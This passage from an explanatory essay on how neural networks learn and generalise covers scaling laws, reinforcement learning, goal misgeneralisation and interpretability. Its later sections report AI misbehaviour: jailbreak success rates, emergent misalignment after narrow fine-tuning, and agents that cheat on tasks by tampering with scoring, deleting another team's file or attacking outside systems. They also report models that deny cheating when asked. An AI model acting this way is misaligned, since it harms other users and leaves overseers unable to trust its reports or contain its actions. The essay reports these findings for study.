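For example, if β were 1 and γ were 0.3, 100 times as much text would extend the usable context tenfold and halve the excess loss. Cagnetta and colleagues measured both exponents for two collections of text, short stories written by language models and Wikipedia articles. The predicted slopes closely matched those of transformers trained from scratch on the same text.

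The theory does derive an exponent, but its scope is narrow. Cagnetta and colleagues couldn't compute the uncertainties by counting word sequences, because there are too many, so they estimated γ from the losses of trained networks. One input to the theory therefore depends on training, although different architectures gave consistent values. The theory also assumes that a network quickly learns to use the context within its reach, an assumption they expect to fail for shallow networks and kernel methods.

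It does not cover the exponent for model size. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) derives a scaling law for the width of a much simpler model, which predicts each token from only the one before it. Cagnetta and colleagues also mention work that found power laws in networks trained on data with no obvious power-law structure, such as random walks on graphs, so the statistics of language may not be the only cause. The exponents used for the largest models are all still fitted to measurements.

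### Practices without a proof

Scaling laws depend on a training method that works at every size. Engineers found such methods largely by trial and error, as Simon and colleagues acknowledge. Theory has explained parts of them afterwards.

Adam usually trains language models much better than plain SGD does, though no theorem shows that it must. Kunstner and colleagues proposed in 2024 that rare words are a main reason. If a token is the correct answer at one position in 10,000, only about one term in 10,000 of the average gradient gives a useful signal to the parameters that matter only for that token. SGD uses the same learning rate for every parameter, so it learns such tokens very slowly. Adam adjusts the step size for each parameter separately, which removes much of this disadvantage. Kunstner and colleagues produced a similar gap between Adam and SGD on images by making some classes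 far rarer than others. Rare words cannot be the whole explanation, since Marek and colleagues found in 2025 that plain SGD can compete with Adam on language models when the batches are very small. The case for Muon over AdamW at large scale also rests on comparisons between training runs.

Engineers who tune the learning rate on a small model have to rescale it for a large one. A hidden neuron adds up signals from n neurons in the layer below. The first Adam step changes each of its n weights by about η, the learning rate, in directions that all push the sum the same way, so the sum changes by an amount proportional to η·n. To keep this change the same at every width, η must shrink in proportion to 1/n. For example, a rate of 0.001 at width 1,000 becomes 0.0001 at width 10,000.

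The Maximal Update Parameterization (μP) includes this rule for hidden layers. In 2022, Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues used it to tune a language model with 40 million parameters and transfer the settings to one with 6.7 billion. The tuning took about 7 per cent as much compute as pretraining the large model. The calculation shows that steps have comparable effects at different widths, which makes it plausible, but does not prove, that the best learning rate stays the same. Hayou proved this in 2025 for deep linear networks. Longer runs and larger batches need their own adjustments, which engineers mostly find by fitting curves to experimental results.

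Large runs also have loss spikes, sudden jumps from which the loss may not recover. Google's 2022 report on PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, describes about 20 of them. After each spike, the engineers restarted from parameters saved about 100 steps earlier and skipped the next 200 to 500 batches. When they trained on the batches from around a spike but started from a different saved point, no spike occurred, so bad data alone could not have been the cause. A common precaution is gradient clipping, which limits the length of the gradient. With a limit of 1, a gradient of length 40 is scaled down to length 1 and keeps its direction. The edge-of-stability experiments show how a step that is too long can cause a spike in a small network, but engineers can't use them to predict when a large run will have one.

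### Predictable loss and unpredictable ability

Even a perfect forecast of the loss would not show which tasks a model can do. One reason is that many tasks require every token in a long series to be right. If the loss on each token of a 50-token answer is 0.1, the model gives the whole answer a probability of e^(−5), or 0.7 per cent. At a loss of 0.02 per token, the probability is 37 per cent. A gradual improvement in loss can therefore take a model from almost always failing to often succeeding. The average loss over all text may also barely change when a model gets better at a skill. If only one token in 10,000 requires that skill, lowering the loss on those tokens by 5 lowers the average by only 0.0005.

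Researchers can partly close this gap for tests chosen in advance. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) proposes formulas that use models trained with less compute to predict how often the model trained with the most compute will solve problems in areas such as mathematics or programming.

In late 2026, how well loss measures ability became a policy question. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the pretraining losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and argued that AI developers should use perplexity to compare models and inform safety standards. On 30 November, OpenAI proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* that developers agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than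 people AI can get* that OpenAI called perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ" but did not specify the first limit.

OpenAI measured its models' losses on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Before the change, models had improved greatly with little help from pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although almost three years separated them. The essay also quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

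Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But a limit based on loss would not account for anything a model gains from reinforcement learning. The table compares loss with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of ability. The figures come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's essay.

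| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

Each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so losses can be compared only within a company. A loss limit of 0.89 for OpenAI's models would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, even though o3 is more capable. According to Faisal, Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's ability but no upper bound.

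Kaplan also argues that developers could easily make the loss look worse than it needs to be. According to 机器之心, they could, for example, change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining or add other training goals. Customers would hardly notice, because they never use the pretrained network directly. Finally, Kaplan objects that a limit on loss alone would push developers towards smaller pretrained models with heavier reinforcement learning, which might be less safe.

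Independent data support a link between loss and ability, though a weaker one. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* covers 19 models with publicly available parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. A linear formula using only a model's perplexity and release date accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in its capability score. At a fixed perplexity, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half as fast as those of the best open models. Perplexity on code and on web text gave similar results, which weakens the objection that OpenAI's choice of code distorted its curve. Ivanov cautions that the pattern may not hold for the leading companies' models, or once a limit gives developers a reason to seek improvements elsewhere.

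### Learning from rewards

In reinforcement learning, the network writes an answer, and a program, a person or another network scores it. Many scores have no useful slope. A program that checks whether code passes its tests returns 1 or 0, and the answer itself consists of separate tokens that cannot change by a tiny amount. Policy-gradient methods get around this by differentiating the probability of each answer instead of its score. Let π(a) be the probability that the network gives answer a, and R(a) the reward for it. The expected reward is the sum of π(a)R(a) over all answers. Only π depends on the parameters, and ∇π equals π∇log π, so

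∇E[R] = Σ R(a)∇π(a) = Σ π(a)R(a)∇log π(a) = E[R·∇log π].

The last expression is an average over the network's own answers, so a sample of them is enough to estimate it. Backpropagation computes ∇log π, and the reward is only a number that multiplies this gradient.

A network with one parameter θ chooses action A with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and otherwise chooses B. A gives a reward of 1 and B gives 0. The slope of log π is 1 − p for A and −p for B. At θ = 0, both actions have probability 0.5. Sampling A gives a gradient estimate of 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and sampling B gives 0 × (−0.5) = 0. The average is 0.25, which is the true slope of the expected reward, p(1 − p). The step follows the gradient because the aim is now to increase the expected reward. With a learning rate of 1, a sample of A moves θ to 0.5 and p to 0.62, while a sample of B changes nothing.

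Subtracting a fixed baseline from the reward leaves the average estimate unchanged, because the average of ∇log π is always zero. With a baseline of 0.5, sampling A gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and sampling B gives (−0.5) × (−0.5) = 0.25, so both samples now give exactly the right slope. In larger problems, a baseline can greatly reduce the noise but cannot remove all of it.

With this method, the network learns slowly when successes are rare. If p is 0.001, there is about a 90 per cent chance that 100 attempts contain no A, and without a baseline the network learns nothing from such attempts. Pretraining still matters partly because it gives the network a reasonable chance of writing a good answer before it receives any reward.

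For a language model, log π is the sum of the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens. The update is therefore next-token training on the network's own answer, with the gradient multiplied by the reward. The same reward may apply to thousands of tokens, whether or not each of them helped, and an answer that exploits a faulty test is reinforced as much as a correct one.

This stage still minimises a differentiable loss if the loss is defined as the negative of the expected reward. The expected reward varies smoothly with the parameters even when each reward is 1 or 0, because the network samples its answers with probabilities that vary smoothly too. If it always output the highest-scoring token, a small change in the parameters would usually leave the answer and its reward the same, and occasionally change both abruptly.

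But this loss differs from the pretraining loss in several ways. The network produces its own training examples, so their distribution changes with every step. The software usually differentiates a stand-in, such as (reward − baseline) × log π, whose value is a poor measure of progress. In the two-action example, with the baseline held at 0.5, its average is 0 at p = 0.5 and only 0.02 at p = 0.99, although the expected reward almost doubles. Common algorithms also limit how far the probability of an answer can move in one round, or rescale the rewards within a group of answers to the same problem, so their steps do not exactly follow the gradient of expected reward.

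The single-pass argument may not carry over either. The answers are new in each round, but engineers often reuse the problems. The estimated slope is then the slope of the expected reward on those problems, and claims about performance on new problems need separate evidence.

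## How networks with low loss behave outside their training data

Two networks can have the same architecture, training data and loss and still compute different functions. Adding a second neuron to the one-neuron network is enough to show this. Let

f(x) = a₁·ReLU(b₁·x) + a₂·ReLU(b₂·x),

and let every training input be positive, with y = 1.5x. If b₁ starts positive and b₂ starts negative, the second neuron outputs 0 on every example. Its slopes are also 0, so gradient descent fits the data with the first neuron and leaves a₂ and b₂ at their random starting values. At x = −2 the first neuron outputs 0, so the second one determines the answer. With b₂ = −0.5, the network outputs 1 if a₂ started at 1, and −1 if a₂ started at −1. Both versions have zero loss on every positive input, and guarantees that assume new data from the same source do not cover negative ones.

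### Equal test scores, different functions

Language models that score almost the same on standard test data can differ widely on other data. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a language model from Google, to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the starting weights of their last layer and the choice of batches, both random. On the standard test sentences, all 100 scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. On pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the second sentence does not follow from the first, accuracy ranged from 0.0 to 66.2 per cent.

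*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes the copies that failed as roughly comparing the words in the two sentences and ignoring their order, while the better copies used grammar. It also cites a 2022 finding by Juneja and colleagues that the two groups lie in separate low-loss regions. They checked the loss only along straight lines between the networks, so curved low-loss paths may still connect the groups.

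In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many networks that do equally well on ordinary test data. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on a much bigger image collection. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets.

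| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Brightness changed | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Familiar objects in unusual settings (ObjectNet) | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Contrast changed | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |

If the scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 ResNets differ by about half a percentage point on standard images and about 11 points on pixelated ones. A network's score on standard images did not reliably predict its score on corrupted ones. But choosing a better seed would recover little of the lost accuracy, because pixelation reduced every network's accuracy by far more than the differences between networks.

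Two ResNet copies with almost the same accuracy also gave different labels to 16 per cent of the standard test images on average, and to 51 per cent of the ObjectNet images.

Some differences in test error between training runs arise only from which examples happen to be in the test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. For the smaller model, the standard deviation of the test error was 0.80 points, but the estimated standard deviation of the error over all possible examples was only 0.21. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of the variation would remain over all possible examples. D'Amour and colleagues also checked for this effect and found that the differences between copies were about what chance would produce on standard ImageNet images, but larger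 on ObjectNet.

Underspecification also occurs in models that aren't neural networks. D'Amour and colleagues used gradient descent to fit a standard epidemic model to early case counts. The model has a transmission rate β and an average infectious period D, but early in an epidemic the number of infections grows at the rate β − 1/D, so the data determine only that difference. For example, β = 0.2 with D = 10 days and β = 0.6 with D = 2 days both give growth of 0.1 a day. Training can find either pair, depending on its starting values, but the first leads to a peak with about 15 per cent of the population infected at once and the second to a peak of about 1.5 per cent.

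### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but fails to in some situations where people want to use the network. Doctors often mark suspicious skin lesions with surgical ink, so ink and cancer often appear together in medical photographs. In 2019, Winkler and colleagues tested a melanoma-detection network on photographs of the same 107 harmless moles with and without ink. It wrongly flagged 17 of them as melanoma without ink and 58 with it.

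More data from the same source would not help here. As D'Amour and colleagues point out, the doctor who drew the mark may have known things that the photograph does not show. The most accurate network for such photographs would therefore use the ink, and it would fail in a clinic where the network is used before a doctor has seen the patient. Some of the BERT copies, by contrast, handled swapped sentences much better than others without doing worse on the standard test. Their training objective therefore did not require the shortcut, although it did little to prevent it.

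### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a network fail. Backpropagation can compute the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel as well as each parameter, so an attacker can move every pixel a small distance ε in the direction that raises the loss:

altered x = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL).

Many small changes can add up to a large one. Suppose a neuron takes a weighted sum of 784 pixels, each with a weight of size 0.1. If every pixel changes by 0.1 in the direction that raises the sum, the sum rises by 7.84. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and typically move the sum by about 0.28.

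Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy tested this method on handwritten digits in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They set ε to a quarter of the range from black to white, which left the digits readable, but one network misclassified 89.4 per cent of the altered digits. Training on both original and altered digits reduced that error rate to 17.9 per cent.

Networks with equal test error can be vulnerable to different changes in their inputs. In a solvable model with one hidden layer of fixed random weights, D'Amour and colleagues calculated a small shift of the inputs that tripled one network's error but barely affected another network with different random weights and the same ordinary test error. In practice, though, many adversarial images that one trained network misclassifies also cause errors in others.

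The attacks that matter most for language models use text, such as a prompt written to get past a model's safety training (a jailbreak) or instructions hidden in a document it processes. In spring 2025, the security company Gray Swan (2025) and the UK's AI Security Institute ran a public contest in which participants made 1.8 million attacks on 22 language models. About 62,000 (3.4 per cent) succeeded. The Decoder, a news site, reports that every model violated its security rules at least some of the time.

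Models have since become harder to jailbreak, but none of the evidence suggests that developers have solved the problem. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, estimates the chance that a single attempt gets a model to help with chemical weapons. In November 2026, its estimates were 1.4 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. These rates are not comparable with those from the 2025 contest, which used different attacks and goals. Even a low rate gives limited protection against an attacker who keeps trying. If attempts were independent, an attacker making 100 of them at 1.4 per cent each would have a 76 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

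### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a network to play it from the screen pixels. The software generated many different levels but always put the coin at the right end. After training, the network reliably reached the coin.

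Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent generally ignored it and carried on to the end of the level, still avoiding enemies and obstacles. It did pick up some coins on the way, and the researchers calculated how often an agent that could not see the coin would run into it by accident. The trained agent missed the coin less often than the blind one would, so it may not have ignored the coin completely. *CoinRun* (2023) trained a similar agent on 100,000 levels and found it 3.63 per cent ahead of a baseline, but suggested that this might only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

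In every training level, the rules "go right", "go to the coin" and "go to the end wall" had all earned the same reward. To tell these rules apart, the researchers made the end wall passable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept moving right. The training method also used a second network, the critic, to estimate future reward. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no clear difference to them. So the two networks had learned different rules from the same training levels, and neither had learned the intended one.

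Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent's skills carry over to the new situation but its behaviour there fits a different aim from the one rewarded in training. Researchers disagree about whether such behaviour shows that a network has a goal. Other games gave similar results. In one, the agent needed keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening chests. It was trained on levels with twice as many chests as keys, then tested on levels with twice as many keys as chests. In the test levels it routinely collected every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless.

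The training levels varied in other ways, but the coin was always at the end. Placing it at random in just 2 per cent of them greatly reduced the failures. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original result and also found that an agent trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to reach coins anywhere.

### Why networks often do work on new inputs

These failures are striking partly because networks handle so many other new inputs well. The CoinRun agent could play levels it had not been trained on. Language models answer questions about code, contracts and personal problems that appear in no training text, and people use them because the answers are usually useful.

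One reason is that a network trained on broad data, with many cameras, writing styles or coin positions, meets fewer inputs in use that differ from all its training data. BiT, which is larger than ResNet-50 and was trained on more data, was about twice as accurate on ObjectNet and almost three times as accurate on pixelated images. D'Amour and colleagues cite several studies in which larger models trained on more data did better on many such tests, roughly in line with their gains on ordinary tests. But BiT networks with different seeds still differed from one another, and on images with changed contrast they differed more than ResNet-50 networks did.

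### Narrow training with broad effects

A network can carry harmful behaviour from its training data over to inputs unlike that data. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The examples contained only code, yet the model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, including praise for dictators. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20 per cent of the model's answers were misaligned on eight selected questions, but only 6 per cent on a set of 48 that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance. When the requests in a control experiment asked for insecure code for a security course, fine-tuning on nearly the same code mostly did not make the model misaligned on unrelated questions.

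In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the result at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When prompted for ten ways to make money quickly, the original GPT-4o listed freelance work. After fine-tuning on wrong car advice, it listed robbing a bank. Fine-tuning on correct advice or secure code did not cause misalignment, so the cause was the content of the training answers, not fine-tuning in general. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers caused similar misalignment, even though a reward carries much less information than a written example.

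Emergent misalignment is not inevitable. *Activation Oracles* (2025) fine-tuned six smaller models on data that was half bad advice and half ordinary conversations. Only one became significantly misaligned, with a misalignment rate of 18 per cent. Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples were enough to reverse the effect in a model trained on insecure code.

A network could reach a low loss on insecure code by changing only how it responds to requests for code. Wang and colleagues attribute the broader change to features that the network had before fine-tuning. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's internal activity into millions of simpler features, each a direction in the space of that activity. They then looked for features that became more active after fine-tuning. One of the strongest, which they called the toxic persona feature, is associated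 with morally bad characters. Adding its direction to the activity of the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the activity of the fine-tuned models reduced their misalignment. On this account, fine-tuning strengthens an existing representation of a bad character, which affects answers on every subject.

Later experiments on other models support this explanation. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four models with public parameters. Strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

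Nadaf took a model with 14 billion parameters and, before any harmful fine-tuning, found a small set of directions in its activity that separated reckless speakers from cautious ones. Fine-tuning normally led to misalignment in 27.7 per cent of answers. Removing those directions throughout fine-tuning lowered this to zero, while removing the same number of random directions made no difference. However, the removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so it doesn't show that the misalignment can be separated from that behaviour. Betley and colleagues' control did not replicate in this model. Misalignment rates were 1.8 to 5.2 per cent after training on insecure code and 4.5 to 8.0 per cent after training on the same code presented as educational.

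Another possible explanation is that further training damages what the model learned from earlier safety training. This cannot fully explain the misalignment, because Wang and colleagues found about as much of it when they fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. A third explanation is that gradient descent finds the broad change more easily than the narrow one. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, cite evidence for this from measures of efficiency and stability. In their own experiments, misalignment mostly increased as the loss on the narrow data fell, and varying the learning-rate schedule did not produce a model with a similarly low loss and clearly less misalignment. The third explanation is compatible with the persona account, since a change that uses an existing feature may be easier to learn.

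### Testing finished models

Developers cannot tell from the training loss how a model will behave outside its training data, so they test it after training. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended. Reuters cited *The Wall Street Journal*, which had described more deception and more difficulty staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI had already required GPT-6 Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before using it internally.

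Independent tests show how much released models differ. Gray Swan's tracker, launched in December 2026, measures how often models cheat on ordinary tasks when working as agents. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary to reach a goal. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

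| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The figures for Claude and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). All these models learned by gradient methods, so training that way does not necessarily lead to a high rate of cheating. The models differ in too many ways for the test to show which part of their training caused the differences in cheating rates.

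Cheating rates also depend on the tasks. *最新安全评估报告：GPT、Claude五款模型集体作弊，GPT-5.4比例最高* (茄子, July 2026) reports results from the UK AI Security Institute's tests of five OpenAI and Anthropic models on cybersecurity problems. All five broke the rules in some runs, at rates from 7.8 per cent to 14.1 per cent (67 of 475 runs for GPT-5.4). Some searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked systems outside the task. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the models did not admit to cheating when asked, so asking them was not a reliable check. The institute used another language model to look for violations, and it describes its rates as lower bounds because that monitor can miss some. It also cautions that cheating need not imply an intention to deceive.

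Measured rates of cheating also depend on the prompt and the checking method. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and had each of the 1,518 runs audited. With no instruction against cheating, 37.1 per cent of the successful runs involved it. The US standards agency NIST had found cheating in 0.3 per cent of its records for the same benchmark, but it counted all runs, not only successful ones. NIST warns that its figures show what its tool detected and are not absolute claims about any model. In Kouremetis's experiment, strict instructions and warnings reduced the tendency to cheat from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent on average, but increased it in four models.

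One clear case in testing is enough to show that a model is capable of a behaviour, but showing that it lacks a dangerous ability is harder. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026, after internal tests of a forthcoming Astra model, OpenAI said only that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. Testing can also cause harm. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. The AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in its own cyber tests, including attempts to put malicious code into a public software project.

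Testing a model many times can also put an upper bound on how often it fails in situations like those tested. If 300 independent runs contain no failures, the failure rate is below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. That may not be low enough for a model in wide use. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs would happen about 100 times in a million uses, but a test of 300 runs would miss it 97 per cent of the time. More runs without a failure would lower the bound, but only for the kinds of situation tested. The CoinRun agent would have passed any number of new levels with the coin at the end, and its failure appeared only when the researchers moved the coin.

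## What inspection of trained networks shows about the learned function

Calling a trained network a fitted curve describes how engineers obtained it but explains little about how it computes its outputs. A function is a pairing of inputs with outputs, and many different mechanisms, or series of steps, can compute the same function. For example, one child may remember that 6 × 7 is 42, while another adds up six sevens. Both can answer any question from the memorised tables, but only the second can work out 13 × 17. Similarly, knowing a network's mechanism can help to predict its outputs on untested inputs.

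### A network that learned modular addition

The clearest example of a recovered mechanism comes from clock arithmetic. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied small transformers trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. For 70 and 60, the sum is 130, so the answer is 17. The network receives each number as an arbitrary token, so nothing in the input indicates that 69 comes just before 70.

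There are 12,769 possible pairs. In a typical version of the experiment, described in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026), the network trains on a random 30 per cent of them, about 3,830, and is tested on the other 8,939. It soon gets every training pair right but does no better than chance on the rest. If training continues, test accuracy later jumps to nearly 100 per cent within a few thousand steps. Power and colleagues reported this delayed jump in 2022 and called it grokking.

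Nanda and colleagues worked out from the weights how the trained network adds:

1. The first layer turns each number a into cos(ωa) and sin(ωa), where ω = 2πk/113, for a few whole numbers k. This places the numbers around a circle.
2. The middle layers combine the two inputs with identities such as cos(ω(a + b)) = cos(ωa)·cos(ωb) − sin(ωa)·sin(ωb), which amounts to adding the two angles.
3. The last layer gives every candidate answer c a score that depends on cos(ω(a + b − c)), added up over the values of k. The score is highest when c is the right answer.

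With k = 1, 70 lies at 223.0 degrees and 60 at 191.2. The angles add up to 414.2 degrees, which is the same direction as 54.2, where 17 lies. Adding angles on the circle therefore gives the remainder without a separate step. But one value of k separates neighbours poorly, since 17 scores 1 and 18 scores 0.998. Adding the scores for k = 40 gives totals of 2 for 17 and 0.39 for 18. The wrong answer 20 still scores 1.91, so a network needs more than two values of k to separate all the answers clearly.

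A pattern in the weights might be a by-product that the network does not use. Nanda and colleagues tested this with ablations, which remove part of a network's internal activity and measure the effect. Removing the few frequencies the network was thought to use ruined its answers, and removing the others did little harm, as expected if the account is right. This is much stronger evidence than a resemblance between the weights and a known formula.

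The jump in accuracy also has a gradual process behind it. Nanda and colleagues divide training into memorisation, formation of the trigonometric method, and a cleanup in which the memorised answers disappear. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), the general method forms before the test loss drops, but interference from the memorised answers overwhelms it at first.

The training loss was already close to its minimum when the network had only memorised, so a better fit cannot be the main reason it later generalised. One likely reason is weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero and is usually set high in these experiments. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) proposes that the network contains one circuit that memorises and one that generalises, and that the general one produces equally confident answers with smaller weights, because it uses one method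 for all the pairs instead of storing something for each. Weight decay therefore slowly favours the general circuit.

Later work limits how far this result extends. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) cites a 2023 finding that networks without attention can learn to do the same task with algorithms that do not use these identities. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) found that grokking weakens as the task goes from adding two numbers to adding five. *A Toy Model of Universality* found that even when networks use the same general method, the particular components and the order in which they form vary between training runs.

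However, the method also appears outside transformers that read tokens. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) trained an image generator to add numbers shown as pictures and found grokking, periodic features and the same identities. All these tasks have a short, exact rule, though, while most of what language models do has no known rule to look for.

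### Learning from examples in the input

A language model can pick up a task from its input without any change to its parameters, which is called in-context learning. If a prompt lists a few English words with their French translations and ends with an English word, the model usually continues with the French one. The function stays fixed, because the examples are part of its input. Similarly, a program that fits a line to data can fit a different line to new points without any change to its code.

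Attention layers can carry out a simple form of such fitting. Take a linear model with weights w = 0 and the examples (xᵢ, yᵢ). One step of gradient descent on half the sum of squared errors gives w = η·Σ yᵢxᵢ, so the prediction for a new input x is

w·x = η·Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x).

This is a sum of the known outputs, each weighted by how well its input matches the new one. A simplified attention layer computes such a sum. With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), η = 0.2 and a new input of 3, the result is 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 6, the correct output for the rule y = 2x.

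Von Oswald and colleagues showed in 2022 that attention layers can implement a step of gradient descent, and that simplified layers trained on linear regression problems end up closely matching that step. In the same year, Garg and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of examples from random linear functions, with a new function in every sequence. The networks predicted almost as well as least squares, the standard method for fitting a line. Since each function was new, the networks could not have memorised it and must have been running some fitting procedure. That procedure need not be gradient descent, as Akyürek and colleagues found that the procedure that best matched a network's predictions changed with the network's depth and the noise in the data.

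The evidence for ordinary language models is weaker. Olsson and colleagues traced much of these models' in-context learning to induction heads, attention components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Furman recounts in *deep learning as program synthesis* that these heads form during a short stretch of training in which in-context learning also improves sharply. Olsson and colleagues had causal evidence from altering the heads in small models, but they relied mainly on correlations for large ones.

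Behavioural tests also give mixed results. In 2022, Min and colleagues replaced the labels in prompts with random ones and found that accuracy on many classification tasks barely fell. The examples seemed mostly to indicate which task and format the user wanted. In 2023, Wei and colleagues swapped the labels and found that large models, unlike small ones, often followed the swapped labels, so the large models were learning something from them. It is well established that small transformers trained on purpose-built problems can implement a learning algorithm internally. For large language models, the experiments show that examples change the answers, sometimes against what the model learned in training, but they do not identify a single algorithm that produces this effect.

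### The same picture from different internals

A network can produce good outputs without having a tidy mechanism like the modular-addition network's. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) show this in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, using two networks that draw the same skull. Each network takes the position of a pixel and outputs its colour, so running it on every position produces the whole picture.

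One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors looked at 15 images at a time and picked the ones to breed from. An evolutionary algorithm then altered the networks behind the chosen images, including their wiring. To compare this network with one trained by SGD, Kumar and colleagues first converted it into an equivalent layered network. They then gave a copy new random weights and trained it by SGD to reproduce the colour of every pixel, which produced a skull that looks identical to the original.

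Researchers can also draw each hidden neuron's activity as a picture. In the evolved network, these pictures show left-right symmetry in the early layers, and separate neurons correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the SGD network, they show irregular patches for 12 layers and become symmetric only at the output. Changing a single weight in the evolved network could open the mouth or close one eye, while every such change in the SGD network distorted the skull in a meaningless way.

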